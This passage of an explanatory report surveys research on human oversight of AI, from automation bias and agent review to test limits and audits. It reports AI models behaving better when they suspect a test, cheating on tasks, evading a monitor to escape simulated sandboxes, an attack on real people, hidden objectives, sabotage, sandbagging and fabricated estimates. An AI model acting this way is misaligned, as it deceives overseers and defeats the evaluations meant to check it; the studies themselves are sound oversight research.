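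Less agreement with the AI is an improvement only when the AI is wrong. In Spillner and colleagues' data, the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less willing they were to change it, and they ask whether judging first might also make people stick to their mistakes. If the AI is highly accurate, the extra correct advice that reviewers reject this way could outnumber the extra errors they catch. Judging first may also help reviewers keep their skills, and it gives the organisation a record of what they thought before the AI influenced them.

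### Discriminatory recommendations

The questions in the heart-sound experiment had known answers. Discrimination is harder to spot, because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose among job or loan applicants. Each received advice from an AI system programmed to be either fair or discriminatory. The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

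Those who used the fair system made less gender-biased choices, but their own biases still affected the results. In interviews reported in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals often put their company's interests before fairness and lacked clear guidance on when to override the AI. These problems differ from failing to notice an unfair recommendation, since a bank employee may recognise one and still follow it if they think the bank would want them to.

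Unequal treatment often shows up only across many decisions. The EU Policy Lab recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data about their own record and possible biases.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving a reviewer relied too heavily on a system requires establishing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. This is difficult in hiring, where people disagree about what counts as fair. The paper concludes that expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove automation bias for now.

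### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent can make a mistake at any of dozens of steps, so its reviewer has to find the error as well as recognise it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 people. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for its user and shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

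In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was supervising. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and made up an estimate. Three of the six people noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website, said that this defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

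The second study asked people to judge finished answers using different summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text summary with claims linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 |
| Text with links to evidence | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 |
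| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 |

These differences could be due to chance or to the tasks, which were different for each summary. People's comments are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

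For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When users of the new interface missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than users of the old one. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but Hong and Roth saw something similar when they showed people GPT-4's explanations, which raised confidence much more than accuracy.

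### Catching planted errors

To decide what to do with a reviewer's objections, an organisation needs to know how often the reviewer objects to wrong outputs and how often to right ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study gives only rough estimates of these rates, each based on 12 to 23 judgements. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both rates with many more judgements, for an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing.

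Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and analyzed 26 of these planted errors. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous, but only 40% of those that were too harsh. By the calculation in the previous section, reversing every score such reviewers objected to would reduce the number of errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

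The experiment was in some ways easier than real review, because the experts had already formed their own opinions and knew to be careful, and the researchers had removed planted errors that required outside knowledge to detect. But teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts agreed only moderately before they saw the AI's scores, so some of their false alarms may have been legitimate differences of opinion. One researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, also decided which scores were correct.

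Dong and colleagues note that the experts rarely changed their own scores, even after recognising a planted error. This is less worrying than it sounds, because an expert who has already given a sound score has no reason to change it when the AI disagrees and is wrong.

Reviewers also need the knowledge to recognise a mistake. The narrator of one biology video said that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, a stage of cell division, although they do so before division begins. The AI caught the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge.

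### Whether people read explanations

An explanation might help reviewers who lack knowledge or time, if they read it. Spillner and colleagues began by studying how explanations affect trust, but changed their plans when they found how little attention people paid to the explanations.

In one study, 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made an initial prediction, saw a suggestion from an AI system that was right 73% of the time, and then made a final prediction. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts about the student had counted for or against it, shown as a bar chart, written text or highlighting in the data table. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the opposite of the AI's suggestion, and 87% of the participants who received it missed it. In 45% of all cases, participants spent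 less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

Spillner and colleagues first took this as a sign that participants were careless, but the data did not support that. Those who decided fastest were at least as accurate as those who took longest. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before participants saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterward, close to the AI's own accuracy. The hidden instruction had also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's initial choice. Participants spent about twice as long on their final choice when the AI disagreed with them.

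Reviewers can sensibly save time by skipping explanations of answers they already believe, but those explanations then can't expose errors that the reviewers share with the AI. For example, a loan officer and a lender's model might both wrongly treat applicants from a certain postcode as risky. If the officer reads explanations only after disagreeing with the model, an explanation that mentions the postcode won't help.

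### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

When people do read an explanation, it may persuade them whether or not the AI is right. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. When given written explanations, people with no previous experience of AI switched almost as often when it was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). People with experience switched 37% of the time when it was wrong and 51% when it was right. Highlighting that contained the same information as the text did not significantly affect switching, so the form of an explanation can persuade people independently of its content.

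One possible remedy is to stop recommending a single answer. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the law that each post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested law with a short justification (the usual kind of explanation), and a third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected. Everyone with AI help handled one post where the AI was right and one where it was wrong. In the version with arguments on both sides, the wrong output gave the best arguments to the wrong law.

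| Kind of help | Correct choices when the AI was right | Correct choices when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a justification | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several options | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, the arguments led to many more correct choices than the single suggestion did. When it was right, they led to slightly fewer. That small disadvantage could be due to chance, but Sekwenz and colleagues could not rule out a real one. If both differences are real, the arguments produce more correct choices overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. An organisation that considers some errors worse than others would need a different threshold.

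The benefit was greatest for plausible errors, such as suggesting a law close to the right one. People often recognised an irrelevant law without the extra arguments. Weighing several options took longer, with a median of 236 seconds rather than 204. It did not improve the reasons people wrote for their reports, which is a drawback because European rules require such reports to be properly justified. The options the experiment did not focus on often had only weak or placeholder arguments. A working system would have to argue for all of them, and reviewers might find the choice harder.

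Listing several options is not enough by itself. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan per case. Some radiologists had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

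The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, beating the group without AI by 12.2 percentage points, the group with a plain diagnosis by 7.2 and the group with a list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot and correct the model's errors. The table supports only part of that conclusion. It shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 (for the list, its first choice).

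| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists were much less likely to repeat a wrong diagnosis when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw the list, but the reasoning made no clear difference compared with a plain diagnosis. They repeated wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with a plain diagnosis. They were also just as likely to give the right diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was wrong, which suggests they either weren't checking the steps closely or already knew the answer.

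Part of the overall gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this also removed the cases in which the choice of format mattered most. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

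The list may have failed where the arguments for and against succeeded because it still ranked the options and gave no arguments against them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five diagnoses also creates an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. The two experiments differ in many other ways, including the task and the participants, so comparing them can only suggest what to test next.

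### Wrong information from any source

Some of the errors that researchers attribute to automation bias in these experiments may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who receives a mislabelled blood test or bad advice from a respected colleague will also make more mistakes. To establish automation bias, a researcher has to show both that people got the answer wrong and that they stopped looking for evidence.

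*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* illustrates how hard it can be for reviewers to catch wrong outputs. In this 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

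In the trial, training did not protect doctors from bad advice. But both groups had AI, so the trial cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Schlicker and colleagues' experiment included that comparison, and people were less accurate with the AI than without it. A human adviser with the same reputation might have had the same effect, though. A direct test would give people the same wrong advice and vary only whether it appeared to come from an AI system, a colleague or a textbook.

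It can also be reasonable to defer to the AI. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, and an AI classifies 96% correctly and makes its mistakes independently. When the two disagree, the AI is right about 86% of the time, so the doctor should usually defer. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50% without the doctor's knowledge, it is right in only 20% of disagreements, and deferring does harm. On this view, the participants in the heart-sound experiment followed a sensible rule but relied on an outdated estimate of the AI's accuracy, and the remedy is to give reviewers a more accurate estimate.

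This defence does not cover the person who saw that the agent had ignored the aquarium's website, and so had specific evidence against its answer, but still accepted it. People also seem to be poor judges of how the AI has affected them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so a high rating did not show whether the AI had helped.

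Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. The medical students' results also weaken the case for harm, since more than twice as many gained as lost. But an average gain doesn't help a patient whose doctor had the right answer and abandoned it after consulting the AI, and a reviewer's job is to catch those cases.

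### Telling reviewers when to doubt the AI

The most promising aids indicate how far to trust a particular output without explaining how the system produced it. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 272 people received information about an AI system's performance in one of five ways. People made better decisions when shown how well the AI had done on similar earlier cases, especially when it was confident and wrong. Stating its overall accuracy, the usual practice, did not improve their decisions. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) appears to describe the same experiment, in which each person made 40 decisions with an AI that was right 80% of the time.

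The participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better, so an organisation that chose its aids by asking reviewers which ones helped them understand the system could discard the one that worked. A record of similar cases can also be built with only black-box access, but someone has to find out the right answers to those earlier cases and decide which count as similar. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment would have had no warning from such a record until it included some of the recent failures.

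Showing the AI's estimate of its chance of being right has had more mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of help with visual puzzles.

| Help shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Avoided wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation written by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Estimated probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |

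Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy on the puzzles from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, and neither explanations nor probabilities produced a detectable further gain. People who saw probabilities avoided more than twice as many of the AI's errors, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Because they could solve only a quarter of the puzzles alone, they had little knowledge to rely on when they doubted the AI.

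A trial with doctors found an improvement in overall performance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the judgements of three other language models from different families.

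The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which helped, though the experiment with 272 people suggests that the general figure did little.

The traffic light depends on other models detecting ChatGPT's errors. In this trial the researchers inserted the errors, and these may be easier for another model to detect than the ones ChatGPT makes on its own. Models trained on similar text can make the same mistake about a disease, and the light would then be green for a wrong diagnosis. Doctors who had learned to rely on the light might check such a case less carefully than they would without it.

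## Why the same answers can come from different reasoning

A track record or a traffic light can help a reviewer decide when to doubt an output, but neither shows how the system produced it. Even someone who could test every possible input couldn't determine this from the outputs alone. Suppose the toy lender asks three programmers to write its scoring system, and each writes a different program.

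- The first calculates 0.1 + 0.3I + 0.2D + 0.3(I × P).
- The second stores the eight scores in a table and looks up the applicant's row.
- The third checks income first. If income is low, the score is 0.3 with low debt and 0.1 with high debt. If income is high, the program starts at 0.4, then adds 0.2 for low debt and 0.3 for a favoured postcode.

All three programs give the right score in all eight tests, so an outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell which one the lender installed. More queries would not help, because there are no other applications to try.

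A mathematical function pairs each input with an output, and a procedure is a series of steps for computing that output. The three programs compute the same function by three different procedures. Infinitely many other procedures would also compute it, since a programmer can always add a step and then undo it.

The difference could matter to a low-income applicant who asks whether the lender used her postcode. Changing her postcode would never change her score, so the answer based on the program's behaviour is no. But the formula reads her postcode and multiplies it by zero, the table uses it to find her row, and the third program never reads it. A regulator who wanted to know which personal data the lender had processed would need a different answer for each program.

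### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea, which grew out of Alan Turing's test, that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation. He imagined an enormous version of the lookup table, in which programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up.

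Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up replies that people wrote in advance. It would converse as well as those people, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on both the behaviour itself and the processing that produces it.

Block accepted that the machine would be impossible to build in practice. If the judge could choose from only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn and took 30 turns, the machine would need replies for about 10⁹⁰ sequences of remarks, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But his argument was about what intelligence means, so the machine only had to be possible in principle.

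The objection is also useful for investigating a real model. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for any existing model to store the product of each pair. A model that reliably multiplies random pairs without a calculator therefore can't just be looking up whole answers. This inference relies on both the model's outputs and an outside fact, the limit on its memory. It rules out looking up whole answers, but the model could still be using any of many other ways to multiply.

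### Timing, mistakes and new inputs

Response times can help distinguish procedures that give the same outputs. The third lending program does less work for applicants with low incomes. If their scores consistently came back sooner, that would be evidence against the table, where looking up any row takes about the same time.

Psychologists have long made similar inferences about people. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits and then say whether another digit was among them. Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, which suggested that people checked the digits one by one. James Townsend later showed that checking all the digits at once can produce the same times if the checking slows down as digits are added. Response times from a commercial model are even harder to interpret, because network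 delays and other customers' traffic affect them, and the provider could delay fast replies.

Mistakes can also hint at which procedure a program uses. Suppose each of the lender's programmers mistyped one number. A wrong entry in the table would affect one kind of applicant. A wrong weight for debt in the formula would shift the scores of all four kinds with low debt by the same amount. In the third program, a wrong bonus for low debt among high earners would affect only two kinds. An outsider who knew the right scores could infer a likely procedure from the errors, but sometimes the errors would fit more than one. If all four high-income scores were 0.1 too high, the cause could be the formula's weight for income or the third program's starting value.

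An unexpected input can be more revealing. Suppose a clerk enters 2 for income, where the form allows only 0 or 1, for someone with high debt and an ordinary postcode. The formula returns 0.7. The table has no such row and returns an error. The third program treats anything except 0 as a high income and returns 0.4. This one query distinguishes all three programs because they compute different functions once 2 is accepted as an input. But a programmer could add rows to the table until it matched the formula on these inputs too, so each new input rules out some procedures but leaves others possible.

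### How much a clean test record shows

With a language model, nobody can try every input, so a tester also has to allow for behaviour that the tests never trigger. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in 100,000 triggers a behaviour, 10,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. If people used the model a billion times a day, the behaviour would still appear about 10,000 times daily. A tester would need around 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

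The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which is 30 times the rate in the example.

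The rule holds only if someone recognises every failure. The teaching experts in Dong and colleagues' study objected to only 44% of planted errors, and at that rate the bound would rise from 3/n to almost 7/n. The tests must also be a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. Random testing is very unlikely to find a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone has deliberately tied to a secret trigger. If the trigger is a random string of eight lower-case letters, a tester typing random strings of that length would need more than 600 billion attempts for a 95% chance of hitting it. Testers can find more failures by guessing where they are likely, but the results then no longer estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

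### When a model suspects a test

A clean test record is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model behaves differently during tests. In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Testers therefore cannot assume that this model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

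The figure does not show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. To find that out, a tester has to raise or lower the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. The figure also does not show that the model can tell tests from real use, which depends on how often the same suspicion arises during real work.

Models sometimes mistake reality for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend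 treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may explain the behaviour.

The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests how large the effect can be. Peralice ran two Anthropic models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, as peralice acknowledges, because it comes from a couple of days' work. It also covers only one task and one added line, which may have worked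 partly as a warning. But the experiment needed only black-box access, and it tests whether information about being tested changes behaviour, which counting suspicious remarks cannot do.

Anthropic's own measure of test awareness uses the model's internals. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each test conversation, and a judge model scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold on this measure in 43% of conversations and Opus 5.5 in 36%. The 43% does not conflict with AISI's 96%, because a model can consider that it is being tested without letting this affect a choice. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

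In the worst case, a model would always behave well when it suspected a test. If such a model passed all 10,000 tests but suspected 96% of them, only the other 400 would be evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate in that state would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. The calculation only indicates how much a tester's conclusion can depend on an assumption that was not tested.

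### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to choose the ones they think are relevant, and typical tests can miss backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A developer who knows the tests can also fix the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

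Someone who sees only a system's inputs and outputs cannot study its parts separately. Suppose two chatbots refuse every request for help with a crime. One may be a model that refuses by itself, and the other a model that would help but has a filter in front of it. Their outputs match, but if someone found a way past the filter, the second chatbot would help with the crime.

With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would alter the output, to search for failures more efficiently than by random testing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability emerges that it had not shown before. Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, can help the auditor trace a fault to its source.

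Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which has added a new argument for white-box access. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that a deceptive model could recognise an evaluation, appear harmless during it and behave differently once deployed. Because this awareness may not appear in the chain of thought, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have white-box access so that they can alter the model's activations during a test.

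Watching a model's actions also has limits when the model is trying to avoid a monitor. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. Those percentages exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so watching the model's actions was still useful.

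In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) instead treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. Their main reason is that it lets an auditor definitively attribute the evidence to the system. For example, a lender's documentation might state that the model ignores ethnicity, but only the model's decisions show how it treats real applicants, including any effect of postcodes that correlate with ethnicity.

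Cen and Alur also see practical advantages in black-box audits, which cost less than the alternatives and don't expose trade secrets. The same audit works for systems built in different ways, and still works after a developer changes the training process. Auditors can run it before release and include hypothetical cases.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient, because it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. They would often supplement it with limited internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its words. But they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an audit required of many companies cannot be tailored to every system.

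Some claims about a model are easier to check from its outputs than others. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and then every year. An auditor with black-box access and suitable data can determine whether a tool selects one group less often than another, because this is a question about its outputs. Showing that a model has no backdoor is much harder with the same access. A single bad output can prove that a fault exists, but if testing finds none, the auditor can only put a limit on how common the fault is.

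Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which makes the required evidence explicit. Like a legal presumption, the null hypothesis stands unless evidence overturns it, and whoever disputes it bears the burden of proof. If the law presumed that a model was safe, a critic would have to find failures. If it presumed the model was unsafe until the developer showed a failure rate below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 random tests without a failure, by the rule of three. The choice of presumption is a legal and political decision that can't be settled with statistics.

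### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test the value of different kinds of access by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers train chatbots to earn high scores from a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human ratings. The team trained Haiku on documents they had written about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of those flaws.

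The model also exploited the other five, and even new ones described in a prompt. This was strong evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this when questioned.

Four teams that knew nothing about the training then had to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same cause.

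| Team | Access | Outcome | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found the planted documents by reading activations | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found them by reading activations and questioning the model | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but only queried the model in practice | Got keywords from the model, then searched the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Failed | More than 70 |

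The third team succeeded without reading the model's internals. They wrote the first words of the model's reply, including the phrase "I should remember not to mention", and collected hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, which gave the team terms to look up in the training data. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the work, calls access to training data crucial.

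The fourth team identified less than 15% of the behaviours. Its members noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but they could not rule out the simpler explanation that its developers had directly trained it to behave oddly. Both sycophancy and direct training fitted the behaviour they saw. The training data would have helped the team tell them apart, because it contained no demonstrations of some of the behaviours.

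The team could have succeeded in principle, since anyone who asked the model about the Oxford study got a description of the flaws. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of access, because the fourth team was made up of researchers from outside Anthropic and was the only team with that level of access. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

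The first team's speed gives only limited support to tools that read activations, because Marks and colleagues later found the same documents with an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the team's phrase. Such a search failed when they started from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate, because it returned only other recipes. But the model's activations while it wrote the recipe included features related to flaws in reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they helped cause the added chocolate. This is evidence for a process explanation that they could not have obtained from the recipe or the training data alone.

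In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the investigation many times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests or false citations. For each behaviour, they trained some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in total. The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

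| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a chat, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words the tool supplies, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
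| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary customer may not have access to these tools because a provider can require the normal chat format. The helper mattered because the agent used the tools poorly by itself. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text, the agent never tried it.

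The way Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour affected the results at least as much as the choice of tool. Continuing raw text with the helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, which are text of that kind. Tools that used activations also helped with some of these models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. But on models trained on demonstrations and more strongly trained not to confess, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent do worse.

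Some of those losses came from how the agent used the evidence. Models whose activations were altered to make them more "honest" often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those faults. In another case, the activations pointed to competitive programming problems, a topic close to the planted habit of writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. The agent asked general questions about coding and missed the habit.

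The test may also favour black-box tools, because the agent only had to name a behaviour. Marks and colleagues also asked their teams for the cause, which the outsiders failed to identify. Tools for reading activations did not improve predictions in CHIVE either, but CHIVE also concentrated on behaviour that prompt edits could reveal.

Other audits confirm how much concealment matters. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not wrongly flag either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, is harder to detect from outside because a model that hides an ability can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*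 (Sheshadri et al., 2025) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify such models. That experiment had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often any method would succeed.

Nobody knows which planted fault most resembles the faults that ordinary training might produce. Planted behaviours come from narrow, deliberate training, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this may leave clearer internal traces than a problem that develops gradually. Marks and colleagues' model also learned its behaviour from documents that stated the key facts outright, and a real audit might have no such documents to find.

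### Reliability without understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that people may not need to know how a system works if it has proved reliable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also adopted treatments because the theories behind them were convincing, and trials later showed that the treatments didn't work. London therefore prefers careful evidence that a diagnostic system is accurate to an explanation of its reasoning, and would restrict the system to the tasks for which that evidence exists.

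In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor may reasonably believe an algorithm's output if it comes from a process that usually gives correct ones, a view they call computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability includes formal testing, checks that small changes do not upset the results, expert judgement and the system's record of success and failure. They add that believing the output does not settle what the doctor should do for the patient.

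The argument is convincing where errors are common enough to measure and someone eventually learns the right answer. The Swedish breast-screening trial measured how many cancers radiologists found with AI support, and its value to patients does not depend on explaining the AI's inner steps. The argument is less convincing for rare and serious failures because, by the rule of three, showing that they are rare enough may take far more tests than anyone can run. The comparison with drugs is also limited. An aspirin tablet works the same way inside and outside a trial, but an AI model may not, and retraining can change it. Its test record supports trust only if the model behaves the same way in use.

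### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a successful model in the hope of learning how a disease or a physical process works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not guarantee this knowledge. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its predictions in the same way that the world produces the outcomes.

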